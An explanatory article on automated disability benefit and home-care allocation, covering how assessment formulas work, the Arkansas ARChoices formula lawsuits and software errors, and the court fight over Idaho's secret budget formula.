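# Automated disability benefit and care allocation: the record so far and its lessons for AI in welfare

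## How do governments decide who gets disability benefits and home care?

Automated disability benefit and care allocation means using formulas and software to decide whether disabled or older people qualify for public support and how much they receive. Governments have used these tools since the 2000s to set home care hours, support budgets and cash benefit payments. Courts, ombudsmen and parliaments have since stopped or changed several of them. Some agencies now also give their staff large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions, summarise documents and draft text.

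Most programmes make two decisions about each person: eligibility, which is whether the person meets the conditions, and allocation, which is how much help an eligible person gets in hours, services or money. Arkansas automated eligibility a few years before allocation. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the state began using an assessment tool, ArPath, for eligibility only in 2013, and in January 2016 it added a second tool that converted ArPath's results into hours of attendant care. After that, a person could remain eligible but lose hours because of a formula. By contrast, US Social Security Disability Insurance pays cash, and past earnings largely determine the amount, so claimants and the agency mostly argue about eligibility.

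### Home care in the United States and Australia

Home- and community-based services are publicly paid help with daily living that lets people stay at home instead of entering an institution. In the United States, the main payer is Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, which the federal government and the states fund jointly. States do not have to offer most of this care, and they often provide it through waivers. Under a waiver, the federal health secretary lets a state depart from certain Medicaid rules so it can limit services to one group or area and cap the number of people it enrols (Congressional Research Service, *Medicaid Section 1915(c) Home- and Community-Based Services Waivers*, 2025).

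Waiver applicants must pass a financial test and a functional test. The functional test requires them to need the level of care that Medicaid would otherwise pay for in a nursing home, hospital or similar institution. States assess whether applicants need help with activities such as eating, bathing, dressing and walking, and most waivers that count these activities require a person to need help with at least three. Average spending on waiver participants may not exceed what their institutional care would have cost. *A Look at Waiting Lists for Medicaid Home- and Community-Based Services* (Burns, Wolk and O'Malley Watts, 2025), an analysis for the health policy organisation KFF, estimated that 5.1 million people use Medicaid home care, about half of them through waivers.

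Australia runs separate schemes for older people and for younger disabled people. In aged care, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025) sets out eight classifications for ongoing services, each with a quarterly budget. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) gives people with permanent and significant disabilities an individual plan with a budget. They must generally apply before they turn 65.

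### One claim, from application to appeal

Ruth, an invented claimant, is 34, has cerebral palsy and lives with her sister. She applies for a home-care waiver in an American state. Her claim follows the procedure that Judge B. Lynn Winmill described in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, a lawsuit over Idaho's waiver for adults with developmental disabilities. The details differ in other states.

Ruth first sends in proof of her income and savings. The agency may use software to compare what she declares with wage or tax records. If the state has filled its places, she joins a waiting list. People with intellectual or developmental disabilities waited 37 months on average in 2025, according to Burns and colleagues.

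An assessor then visits, talks to Ruth and her sister, looks at her medical records and fills in an assessment instrument, a fixed questionnaire about what a person can and cannot do. Idaho's had about six pages of boxes, which the assessor filled in by hand. For using the toilet, the assessor chose among four levels: independent, supervision, assistance or total support. The assessor had to judge whether a person needed "assistance" or "total support", and the choice affected funding.

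Next the assessor enters the answers in a computer form, and an allocation formula turns them into hours, a funding level or a budget. Idaho's software started from a dollar figure, the "constant", and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One real participant's constant for 2011–2012 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. Some programmes let the assessor or another official override the computer's result in an individual case. Without an override, an assessor who thinks the figure is wrong for Ruth can only reconsider the answers.

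Ruth learns the result from a notice, a letter explaining what the agency decided, why, and how to challenge it. Idaho's software exported the figures into the notice automatically. She then draws up a service plan that must fit within the budget. A care manager at the state agency approves or refuses the plan and sends a second notice.

A year later the state reassesses Ruth, the software produces a smaller budget, and she appeals. When an agency denies or cuts someone's Medicaid or similar benefits, US law gives them the right to an administrative appeal, called a fair hearing. Ruth may also have a right to continued benefits, meaning she keeps her old level of help during the appeal. Under federal Medicaid rules, she must generally ask for the hearing before the cut takes effect, and the state may seek repayment if she loses. First-time applicants don't have this protection because they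 have no earlier level of help to keep.

Even a prompt appeal may achieve little if the person who hears it has narrow powers. Idaho's hearing officers could uphold the care manager's decision or send it back, but they could not change a budget or approve services that the care manager had rejected. In a merits review, the reviewer can decide the case afresh and replace the original decision, rather than only check whether it was lawful. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal has this power over many government decisions.

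The Social Security Administration (SSA) Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) describes how claimants can appeal decisions on US cash disability benefits. First, a person who took no part in the original decision reconsiders it. An administrative law judge, an agency official with protected independence, then weighs the evidence independently and may take new evidence and hear witnesses. Claimants can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and, after that, to the federal courts.

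Lawyers and researchers use the word "contestability" for the degree to which a person affected by an agency's decision can find out how the agency reached it, challenge it and get it changed.

Older Australians go through similar stages. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged care assessment manual* (2026) covers triage, an assessment with the government's Integrated Assessment Tool, a support plan and a review of that plan. As in Idaho, the assessor asks questions first. A rules-based algorithm then sorts people into funding levels, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

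### Five kinds of automation

In discussions of welfare, "the algorithm" can mean any of at least five different tools, which fail in different ways.

A points score gives each answer a value, adds up the values and compares the total with a threshold. Case-mix grouping, a similar method, sorts people into groups with similar expected care costs and gives each group a set amount. Arkansas used such a grouping from 2016, and Australia's eight classifications work the same way. Both methods are rule-based, meaning that officials or their contractors fix the thresholds in advance and the same answers always lead to the same result. Designers may well have based the groups on studies of how much care people used, but the software does not learn from new cases.

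A statistical budget formula has the shape of Idaho's calculation:

budget = constant + (amount for answer 1) + (amount for answer 2) + …

Analysts usually calculate the amounts by regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce past spending on people whose answers are known. They fit the formula to this data once, and the agency then applies it as a fixed rule. If the state underfunded a need in the past, the formula will tend to underfund it again. A person with a rare combination of needs gets an amount that reflects more common cases.

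Data matching is also rule-based. A computer compares two sets of records about the same person, such as the income declared to a benefits agency and the income in tax files, and flags any difference. If the records cover different periods or measure different things, they can differ even when the claimant has made no mistake.

Developers train a predictive model on many old files with known outcomes, such as claims that reviewers later found to contain an error. The model then estimates how likely a new file is to have the same outcome, and agencies can use the estimates to choose which files a person should check. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SSA uses AI to flag potential errors in disability decisions and to group similar claims for review.

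An LLM that drafts or advises has also learned from data, mostly very large amounts of text, but it produces language instead of a score or a sum. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues built one for unemployment claims. It suggested topics that an adjudicator (the official who decides the claim) might follow up, then drafted questions for the claimant or employer, which the adjudicator could edit or delete. Unlike a points score, an LLM can give different wording, and sometimes different advice, on the same facts.

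A tool's power depends on how far its results bind officials, whether it is rule-based or learned from data. A simple points score that officials must follow has more power than a sophisticated model that only changes the order in which they review files. When a computer makes a decision about a person, or produces a result that an official must adopt, the process is usually called automated decision-making. Any of these tools can cause severe harm if officials don't check its results properly. Magesh and colleagues note that a system Michigan introduced in 2013 to identify unemployment fraud led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants.

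### The case for standardised decisions

The best argument for using a formula in these decisions is fairness. Two people with the same needs should get the same help, but when officials decide case by case, the outcome depends partly on which official reviews the file.

There is strong evidence that decisions on US disability benefits depend on which judge hears the claim. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that judges with more than 200 cases in fiscal year 2023 allowed between 6 and 95 percent of claims, with an average of 57 percent. In one office, one judge allowed 91 percent and another allowed 21 percent. Regional differences cannot explain a gap within one office, and the agency assigns hearings by rotation. *Social Security Disability* (2017), by Congress's audit body, the GAO, used a statistical model to control for the characteristics of claimants, judges and offices.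 It found that a typical claim's chance of success could still vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

The inspector general's auditors concluded that an extreme allowance rate does not by itself prove error, because the Appeals Council had found the outlying judges' decisions generally accurate. That is true, but it does not help claimants much, because two judges could reach opposite results on the same file and both pass the council's review. The council checks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error or abused discretion. Twelve of the 27 hearing-office employees the auditors interviewed said judges do interpret the same evidence differently.

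Luck also affects decisions made before the hearing stage. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) compared the examiners who make the first decision and estimated that the choice of examiner could decide the outcome for 23 percent of applicants.

Outright error is harder to measure. In fiscal year 2023, the decision itself was inaccurate in 17 percent of cases in which the US food aid programme SNAP denied, suspended or terminated benefits. The overall error rate was 44.5 percent, but that rate also counts unclear notices, missed procedures and lateness, as the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains. Magesh and colleagues therefore repeat a popular but misleading figure when they write that 44 percent of SNAP denials are incorrect. The next year, the overall rate was 43.81 percent nationally and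 82.30 percent in Georgia, according to a table in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS). Benefit amounts can also be wrong, and USDA (2026) put over- and underpayments together at 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025. Staff who already work with state computer systems make these decisions, so the rates are not a clean measure of human error. Still, getting about one in six decisions to refuse or stop benefits wrong sets a low standard for any replacement.

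Delay is the second complaint against individual judgment. The Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals* shows that a first decision on a disability claim took 226 days on average in fiscal year 2025, and a reconsideration another 241. A claimant who met both averages spent 467 days on these two stages before any hearing began. For the fiscal year to April 2026, the agency reported a shorter average of 194.7 days for first decisions, with 852,875 claims pending, although it had 15 percent fewer permanent staff than in 2024. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news summary of the agency's own release, gives a higher backlog figure of 911,000 for the whole fiscal year. The Australian National Audit Office noted that about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025,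 and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

Limited budgets also push states to standardize how they allocate care. When a legislature fixes the budget, extra hours granted by a generous assessor in one county leave fewer for people in another. More than 600,000 people in 41 US states were on waiting or interest lists for Medicaid home care in 2025, and those who got services had waited 32 months on average. Burns and colleagues warn against reading the lists as a count of unmet need, because more than half of the people on them live in states that do not check eligibility first, and over 80 percent can get some other Medicaid home care while they wait. States still face pressure to limit spending, since the Congressional Budget Office expects the 2025 reconciliation law to cut federal Medicaid spending by $911 billion over a decade, and home care is largely optional for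 states. Regulators have also pushed for standardization. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, federal officials approved the state's new waiver on the understanding that it would allocate hours with an "objective tool".

None of this shows that a formula gets the amount right. A formula can treat everyone alike and give everyone too little. But suppose that the formula is sound. How much of the luck does it remove? The Netherlands offers a good test, because its disability insurance is among the most rule-based anywhere. Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Exercise of Discretion in Disability Insurance Awards*, studied about 400,000 applications from 2006 to 2017. The scheme defines a degree of disability:

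degree of disability = (1 − earnings the person could still make ÷ earnings before disability) × 100

A physician scores the applicant's limitations on a standard list, and an algorithm searches a database for jobs the applicant could still do. An occupational assessor reviews the matches and picks at least three. The applicant's remaining earning capacity is the median hourly wage of the three best-paying matches, multiplied by the shortest working week among them. Applicants who have lost less than 35 percent of their earnings get nothing, and above that threshold the benefit rises in steps with the size of the loss.

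An applicant who used to earn €800 a week and whose matched jobs imply earnings of €480 has a 40 percent degree of disability and receives 28 percent of former pay. If the assessor rules out the best-paid match as unrealistic and those earnings fall to €416, the degree rises to 48 percent and the benefit to 35 percent. Dutch assessors used this limited override more often for people who had earned low wages. Applicants just above the 35 percent disability threshold had earned 7 percent less per hour than those just below it, although the formula itself favours high earners.

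Outcomes still depended partly on which assessor an applicant got. The researchers estimated that a rejected applicant from the top third of earners would have a 13 percent chance of an award with a different, randomly chosen assessor, while a rejected applicant from the bottom third would have almost no chance. Low earners with a full award had a 7 percent risk of getting a smaller one if reassessed this way. In the journal version of the study, Garcia-Gomez and colleagues conclude that rule-based evaluation can reduce this variation but not eliminate it. The assessors' discretion made decisions less consistent, but it also let them respond to a disparity the formula left out, which was that low earners had to be more severely impaired than high earners to qualify for the same degree of disability.

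## What happened when Arkansas let a formula set home-care hours?

Dutch assessors can reject a job match that looks unrealistic, but Arkansas took that kind of discretion away from its home-care nurses in January 2016. It merged two waivers, one for people aged 65 and over and one for younger adults with physical disabilities, into a programme called ARChoices, and a formula began setting the hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas, the nonprofit law office that sued the state, describes the change in *ARChoices*, its guide for claimants. Until 2013 a nurse visited the applicant, asked about 30 questions and set the hours, up to about 48 a week for older people and 56 for younger ones. From 2013 until the 2016 change, the nurse asked more than 280 questions from an assessment called ArPath but still chose the hours.

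Lecher (2018) reports in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that the state said the old system invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and called the new assessment "much more objective". Recipients replied that nobody had produced evidence of such bias in Arkansas. The state also maintained that its federal waiver required the formula, a claim that became important in court.

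### How the formula turns answers into hours

Arkansas used a case-mix grouping called Resource Utilization Groups. Brant Fries, a health policy professor at the University of Michigan, began developing such algorithms for nursing homes in the 1980s. InterRAI, the nonprofit research network that Fries headed when Lecher wrote, licenses them to software vendors.

The nurse first scores how much help a person needs with tasks such as eating, turning in bed and using the toilet. The scale runs from 0 (independent) through 3 (limited assistance) and 4 (extensive assistance) to 6 (total dependence). The nurse also records diagnoses, symptoms and treatments. Only about 60 of the roughly 280 items in the assessment affect the result.

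The software then works down a ranked list of seven categories. *Comparing the case-mix of frail older people at home* lists them in order as rehabilitation, extensive services, special care, clinically complex, impaired cognition, behaviour problems and reduced physical function. A ventilator or feeding tube can place someone near the top, while a person with none of the listed conditions goes into the last category. Within each category, the software divides people again by how much help they need with daily activities. This produces 23 groups (Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke, 2023, *Resource Utilization Groups in transitional home care*).

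Researchers give each group a weight, which they calculate from records of the care people used:

weight = average care used by the group ÷ average care used by everyone

*Signs of Inequality*, a study of European home care, reports a set of weights from Ontario that range from 0.49 for the lowest group to 5.15 for the highest. The weights measure how much care each group typically uses relative to the others. A state still has to choose how many hours each group should get, because the weights are only relative. Arkansas chose its own figures, and Legal Aid says the state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them.

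A small change in one answer can move a person into a different group. Martin, an invented client, has severe arthritis and falls into the last category, reduced physical function. The boundary and weights come from a table Ohio once used for nursing homes, *Resource Utilization Groups RUGIII Classification System* (2016). The hours are invented, assuming the state gives 25 hours a week for a weight of 1. Martin's scores for daily tasks give him an index of 9. At his next assessment, the nurse decides that he needs limited rather than extensive help with using the toilet, which lowers his index to 8.

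| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Help with using the toilet | extensive (4) | limited (3) |
| Index for daily activities | 9 | 8 |
| Group boundaries | 9 to 10 | 6 to 8 |
| Weight | 1.3925 | 1.0892 |
| Hours a week | 34.8 | 27.2 |

Martin loses 7.6 hours a week, or about 33 a month, because of one judgment about one task. If he had started with an index of 10, the same judgment would not have reduced his hours. Lecher reports that in Arkansas, too, scoring a 3 instead of a 4 on any of a few items meant that some people lost dozens of hours a month. Fries did not call this a mistake and said that there are always people at the margin. That is true of any system with thresholds, and it is a good reason to let someone adjust the result. Fries says he advises governments to allow such adjustments and either preserve existing clients' hours or reduce them gradually, but that Arkansas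 did not listen.

The groups also predict individual needs only roughly. In earlier studies they explained 37 to 44 percent of the variation in how much paid and unpaid care people used, according to *Signs of Inequality*. When Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke tested them on 1,680 episodes of care for people in Ontario who had recently left hospital, the figure was 23 percent. Much of the variation therefore lies between people in the same group. A nursing home with a hundred residents can cope because those who need less care than average offset those who need more. A person living at home whose allocation is too low cannot draw on care that others don't need.

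Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the Arkansas cases, argued that a person could lose hours by getting sicker, since an illness such as pneumonia might move them into a different category. Fries denied this and said the algorithm accounts for it. Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke found that care use fell as expected from group to group within a category, but not from one category to the next. This makes De Liban's claim more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the patients they studied differed from Arkansas' long-term clients.

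### Who lost hours

The department told a court that it did not regularly count how many people had lost hours under the formula. When it checked in May 2016, it found that 47 percent of the programme's members, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said that a substantial share had gained hours, but they released no figures on the size of the gains or losses, so nobody outside the department could tell whether the formula had reduced care overall or mainly moved it from some people to others.

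About 100 people went to Legal Aid in the first year or so. Most had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20 and 60 percent of them. People with large cuts are the most likely to look for a lawyer, so this group doesn't represent everyone. But the hours available under the formula also suggest that people with severe disabilities lost the most. Nurses had previously been able to give a younger disabled person 56 hours a week. The formula's nominal maximum was 81, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it. Only 158 people were in the group that received 46 hours, and most others could get fewer than 40 unless they met special criteria, such as depending on a breathing machine.

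Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours of home care a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse who told her could not explain why. De Liban says other nurses told clients, "It's not me; it's the computer." Craig Cloud, who ran the state's aging division, and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

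### The federal trial and the software errors

In May 2016 Legal Aid sued in federal court for two people. Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, faced a cut from 46 hours a week to 35. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, faced a cut from 56 to 32. Both kept their old hours at first because they had also appealed within the agency, according to Davis in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Ledgerwood won his appeal in June, when a hearing officer found that the department had not adequately explained the cut in writing, and Ledgerwood then left the federal case. In July Judge D. P. Marshall Jr. ordered the state to maintain Jacobs' hours until the case ended. He refused to stop the state from using ArPath for everyone else, according to the order in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016).

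The trial that October exposed an error that no one in the department had noticed. De Liban asked Fries, who was testifying about the formula, to work out a client's group by hand from the assessment. Fries did this for Jacobs and got a different result from the state's software. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that the department would restore Jacobs' hours.

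The state's software vendor, the Center for Information Management, had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes. Fries later reported to the state that this had adversely affected about 19 percent of all beneficiaries, or roughly 1,500 to 1,700 people. Whether this was an error is disputed. The vendor's president said the company had believed it was using the right version, and New York used the same one. Fries called the choice between versions "very, very marginal", although according to the report to the state, the version with diabetes was a slightly better match for Arkansas. In December 2017 a state official still believed the software was not counting diabetes.

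The cerebral palsy error is undisputed. The vendor had coded the condition incorrectly, and its president called this "an error on our part". The mistake produced wrong results for hundreds of people and in most cases lowered their hours. The Markup (2020) also reports that Legal Aid learned of both problems through litigation. It puts the total number of people affected in the hundreds, which is too low if Fries's 19 percent is right.

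Ordinary appeals had not uncovered either problem. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural arguments. Claimants could dispute a nurse's answers but had no practical way to discover that the software was mishandling correct ones. In emails that Lecher saw, officials discussed whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to correction, and one official eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

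Jacobs won because the department had not given her an adequate written explanation, a narrower point than the software. Marshall barred the department from cutting her hours until it gave her one. In the final judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas rejected her other main claim, that the state had no ascertainable standards for deciding hours. Jacobs died a week later, aged 90. The court awarded Legal Aid $83,787 in fees and costs. The state had asked for a much smaller award, arguing that Jacobs would have won her agency appeal if she had not dropped it. She might have, since Ledgerwood won on appeal. But Ledgerwood won because of a poor explanation, and another win on that ground would not have uncovered the diabetes problem.

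The department then revised its notices to list which answers had changed since the previous year, and resumed using the formula. Dobbs got her hours back after the ruling and then lost them again. De Liban says the department quietly restored them during her appeal, around the time it learned of the cerebral palsy error.

### The state lawsuit over public notice

In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court with a different argument. Arkansas law requires an agency to announce a new rule at least 30 days in advance and take public comments. The plaintiffs said the state had never properly announced the formula.

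The rulemaking papers gave them good evidence. In the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Financial Impact Statement*, officials said that merging the two waivers would help run the programme more efficiently and offer a consistent set of services. They attributed the extra cost to a higher hourly rate for personal care, a waiting list and expected growth. Their explanation did not mention a formula. In a section on people who hire their own helpers, the Arkansas Administrative Code's *Rule 016.06.15-021* said that the nurse would determine how many hours of attendant care an ARChoices client needed.

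Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the state from reassessing the seven plaintiffs or cutting their hours. The plaintiffs, all severely disabled, said the formula had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. That average covers only the seven of them, not the whole programme. They described harms including going without food, staying in soiled clothes and facing a higher risk of falls, according to a case summary by Midpage. The state appealed, arguing that the harm was speculative or that money could make up for it, that it had substantially complied with the notice law, and that the plaintiffs should have finished their agency appeals first. The Arkansas Supreme Court rejected these arguments in November 2017 and agreed that such harm was irreparable and that the plaintiffs would probably win.

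They won on 14 May 2018. Griffen ruled that the state's notice had not mentioned the new method, and pointed out that a letter had told clients they would keep receiving "the same services". This time the order covered the whole state, and barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule.

Within days the department proposed an emergency rule, which can take effect without public notice, and a council of legislators approved it. Officials said Griffen's order had created the emergency by leaving them no way to assess anyone. Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that Griffen suspended the rule and on 23 May held the department in contempt of court, calling the situation "a manufactured emergency". Griffen noted that no official had testified to asking the federal government whether the waiver required the formula.

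The state did ask, and in June George Failla, an official at the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, wrote that the agency had approved no alternative to the formula and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban replied that the state had sent Failla a slanted question, that federal regulations do not require an algorithm, and that Arkansas nurses had used their discretion alongside ArPath until 2016, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. He had a point about the earlier practice, but the federal government paid about 70 percent of the programme's costs, and state officials feared it would withhold the money if they ignored the email. Failla had ruled out nurses' discretion as the way to allocate hours, which is different from letting a nurse correct a formula's result in an unusual case, as Fries had recommended.

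### Five months without a fallback

While the two sides argued over what could replace the formula, the state awarded no hours to new clients and carried out no annual reassessments. The newspaper reported on the backlog three times in 2018.

| 2018 | New clients waiting for hours | Annual reassessments overdue |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | 870 | 1,360 |
| 31 August | 1,869 | 2,411 |
| 8 October | almost 2,400 | more than 2,800 |

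New clients suffered most, because they had no earlier hours to fall back on. Existing clients were less affected by an overdue reassessment, and those who faced a cut may have welcomed the delay. Luke Mattingly, who ran an agency that provided care for older people, agreed that the state had been wrong to cut people's hours, but he told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that "30 hours still goes a long way" for someone with none. He said the freeze was keeping others from getting the help they needed to stay out of nursing homes.

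Much of the delay was avoidable. The department had planned to publish a permanent rule soon after the May ruling, dropped the plan after the contempt hearing, and in June asked Griffen whether it could start again. It held five public hearings in July. Legal Aid meanwhile filed another lawsuit to force a return to nurses' discretion. Griffen's order did not include an interim method for assessing people, and the department had not prepared one in case it lost.

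Legislators approved the permanent rule in September, although the public health committees of both chambers had recommended against it after hearing from people whose hours the formula had cut. Representative Kim Hammer, who chaired the panel that cleared the rule, said the formula was "not the system we want". The plaintiffs had won their case about public notice, but the state had since given proper notice. On 8 October Griffen lifted the ban, and the department began to clear the backlog with the same formula.

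In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court voted five to two to overturn the contempt finding. Justice Shawn Womack wrote that Griffen had told the department to adopt a proper rule and that the emergency rule qualified as one. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, arguing that the department had evaded the order and had offered no evidence of an emergency, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. By then Arkansas had replaced the formula.

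### The replacement and the 2023 settlement

The new system, which started in January 2019, estimates how many minutes of help a person needs with tasks such as dressing, eating and bathing, and adds them up. This is easier to follow than a flowchart of 23 groups, and officials said it would respond better to individual needs. The system also limited spending per person to $30,000 a year for people who need total or extensive help with moving about, eating and using the toilet, $20,000 for those who need such help with only two of these activities, and $5,000 for everyone else. At $18 an hour, the rate the state had set for personal care in 2016, these limits would cover about 32, 21 and 5 hours a week.

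The state was open about wanting to slow spending on older and disabled people by enough to cover its share of extending Medicaid to more low-income adults, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Mark White, a deputy director in the department, expected few people to lose benefits and noted that clients could also get 64 hours a month of ordinary Medicaid personal care. The state let people who were already above the top limit keep their full level of care for a year and 95 percent of it for the next. It also allowed temporary increases in exceptional circumstances, such as the death of a caregiver. The 2016 formula had included neither measure, although Fries had recommended a gradual change.

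But by April 2019 about 30 people had told Legal Aid that the state had removed them from the programme because the new assessment found their needs too small or too great for it. TechTonic Justice, the organisation De Liban now leads, says in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the new system found 30 percent of the programme's members ineligible. That figure comes from the state's opponents, and it refers to assessment results rather than to people who permanently lost care. Even so, a finding of ineligibility did more damage than most of the cuts under the old formula, because it took away every hour of care.

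For many people these decisions took effect at once, even if they appealed. Ginger Elder sued in May 2019, and Benjamin Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore joined her in 2020. All three had appealed immediately and asked to keep their care during the appeal, as they had a right to do. The department cut it anyway and left them for months without help to bathe, cook or get out of bed. TechTonic Justice says lawyers had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

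People who sue a state over Medicaid generally cannot recover money for the care they missed, so the lawyers also sued individual officials. Officials are usually immune too, but a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and an appeals court agreed. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000. Each plaintiff received $120,000, and the rest went to Legal Aid for fees and costs. A spokesman said the department was committed to providing services to eligible people but could say little until the court formally closed the case.

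The settlement changed what happens when someone disputes their hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, but it did not change how the state calculates them. Under the earlier rules, a person had to appeal within ten days of the notice to keep their hours during the appeal. The state agreed that anyone who appeals on time will now keep their care automatically unless they choose otherwise, and it extended the deadline from 30 days to 35. It also agreed to revise its notices and report regularly to Legal Aid on the number of appeals. A separate proposal, Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals*, added to a published manual the rules that turn ARChoices assessments into levels of need.

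Other states still use interRAI's tools to allocate care. After Nebraska adopted one, nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities lost funding for their daily care, according to an NBC News investigation summarised in KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). A Nebraskan who relies on this care sued in May 2026, backed by groups including Legal Aid of Nebraska and TechTonic Justice. In August, the state said it would hire an independent firm to evaluate how it uses the tool.

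## What went wrong with Idaho's secret budget formula?

In Arkansas, the errors in the software came to light only at a trial. Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, and would not show it to the people affected, telling them it was a trade secret. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated the US Constitution. In January 2026 the state was still looking for a replacement.

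### How the formula predicted costs

Idaho's analysts had used regression on past participants' assessments and Medicaid care costs to set the constant and the amount, or weight, for each answer.

As an invented example, suppose the state has records for four people and uses one answer, whether the person needs total support to use the toilet. The two who don't need it cost $20,000 and $24,000 last year, and the two who do cost $40,000 and $52,000. With a single yes-or-no answer, the regression's constant is the average cost for people who answered no, $22,000. The weight is the difference between the two groups' averages, $46,000 − $22,000 = $24,000.

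budget = $22,000 + $24,000 (only if the person needs total support)

If Ruth, the invented claimant with cerebral palsy, needs total support, she gets $46,000. That amount is an average, so the person whose care cost $52,000 would get $6,000 too little.

Now suppose the payment records for that person are incomplete and show only $22,000. The average for people who need total support drops to $31,000, and so does Ruth's budget. If the analysts spot the bad record and discard it, the average is $40,000. Ruth still loses $6,000, even though her needs haven't changed, because the discarded record belonged to the person who needed the most care.

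A state can also change the weights or the list of answers that count. In a second invented example, Ruth gives the same answers two years in a row.

| | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $18,000 | $21,000 |
| Needs total support with the toilet | +$14,000 | +$9,000 |
| Needs nursing services | +$8,000 | +$5,000 |
| Lives with family | not counted | −$4,000 |
| Ruth's budget | $40,000 | $31,000 |

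The same revision would add $3,000 to the budget of someone who lives alone and has none of these needs. The state could therefore cut the budgets of people with severe disabilities while keeping its total spending steady.

### The 2011 cuts and the trade-secret claim

In July 2011 Idaho changed the formula's weights, variables and constant at the same time. Many participants then received lower budgets, according to Midpage's summary of a later appeal. The plaintiffs alleged cuts of up to 40 percent, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

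Judge Winmill described three of the plaintiffs in his 2014 decision in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. K.S., a 34-year-old man with Down's syndrome and heart failure, faced a 25 percent cut that would have forced him to drop or greatly reduce the community programmes where he met people. B.B., 26, faced a 27 percent cut that put his part-time job at risk, because he could work only with a job coach, who cost $13,650. N.R., a 46-year-old woman, lost the therapy in which she was learning to communicate what she wanted.

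The letters announcing the new budgets gave the amount but no reason for the change. When participants asked how the state had calculated the cuts, officials called the formula a trade secret. The Associated Press (2016) reported that officials later offered to show it to 12 people if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but the group refused. Signing might have helped those 12 with their own appeals, but they could not have shared what they found with thousands of others whose budgets came from the same spreadsheet.

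The plaintiffs sued in January 2012. The court blocked the cuts, and the two sides then agreed on a preliminary injunction that restored the plaintiffs' earlier budgets and let them copy documents about the formula. In March 2014 Winmill extended this protection to everyone in the programme. His order covered seven dated versions of the tool, training materials and the data behind the regression, once the state had removed people's names. The public could get the spreadsheets and methods through a records request. The state estimated that restoring everyone's budget would cost $16.4 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated about $30 million a year, according to *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016) by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation whose Idaho branch represented the plaintiffs.

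In June 2016 the US District Court for the District of Idaho issued a *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016), to which the state had agreed. It confirmed the right to inspect and copy the state's budget methods and declared that two exemptions in Idaho's public records law did not cover them. By then the plaintiffs' experts had used the disclosed material to examine how the state built the formula.

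### Letters that explained nothing

Winmill's first rulings dealt with the state's letters, not its calculations. Due process under the Constitution requires a government to follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's property, and the Supreme Court has held since 1970 that this protects people who already receive welfare benefits. The government must give them the reasons for a cut in enough detail that they can contest it.

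By 2014 the state had drafted a new notice with a section headed "Why Your Budget Has Changed". The section attributed the change to some combination of four possible causes: new answers in the needs inventory, new scores in a behavioural assessment, changes to the budget tool and changes in Idaho law. It did not specify which ones had changed a participant's budget.

The state argued that people could work this out by comparing the attached answers with the previous year's. Winmill pointed out that some answers had no effect on the budget, so the comparison could mislead them. The state had to give its own reasons, and could not leave participants to do the maths and hope that their analysis matched the state's. In the second invented example, Ruth's answers are identical in both years, so she would learn nothing by comparing them. The federal Medicaid agency had found the notice consistent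 with its rules, but Winmill held that the constitutional question was for the court to decide.

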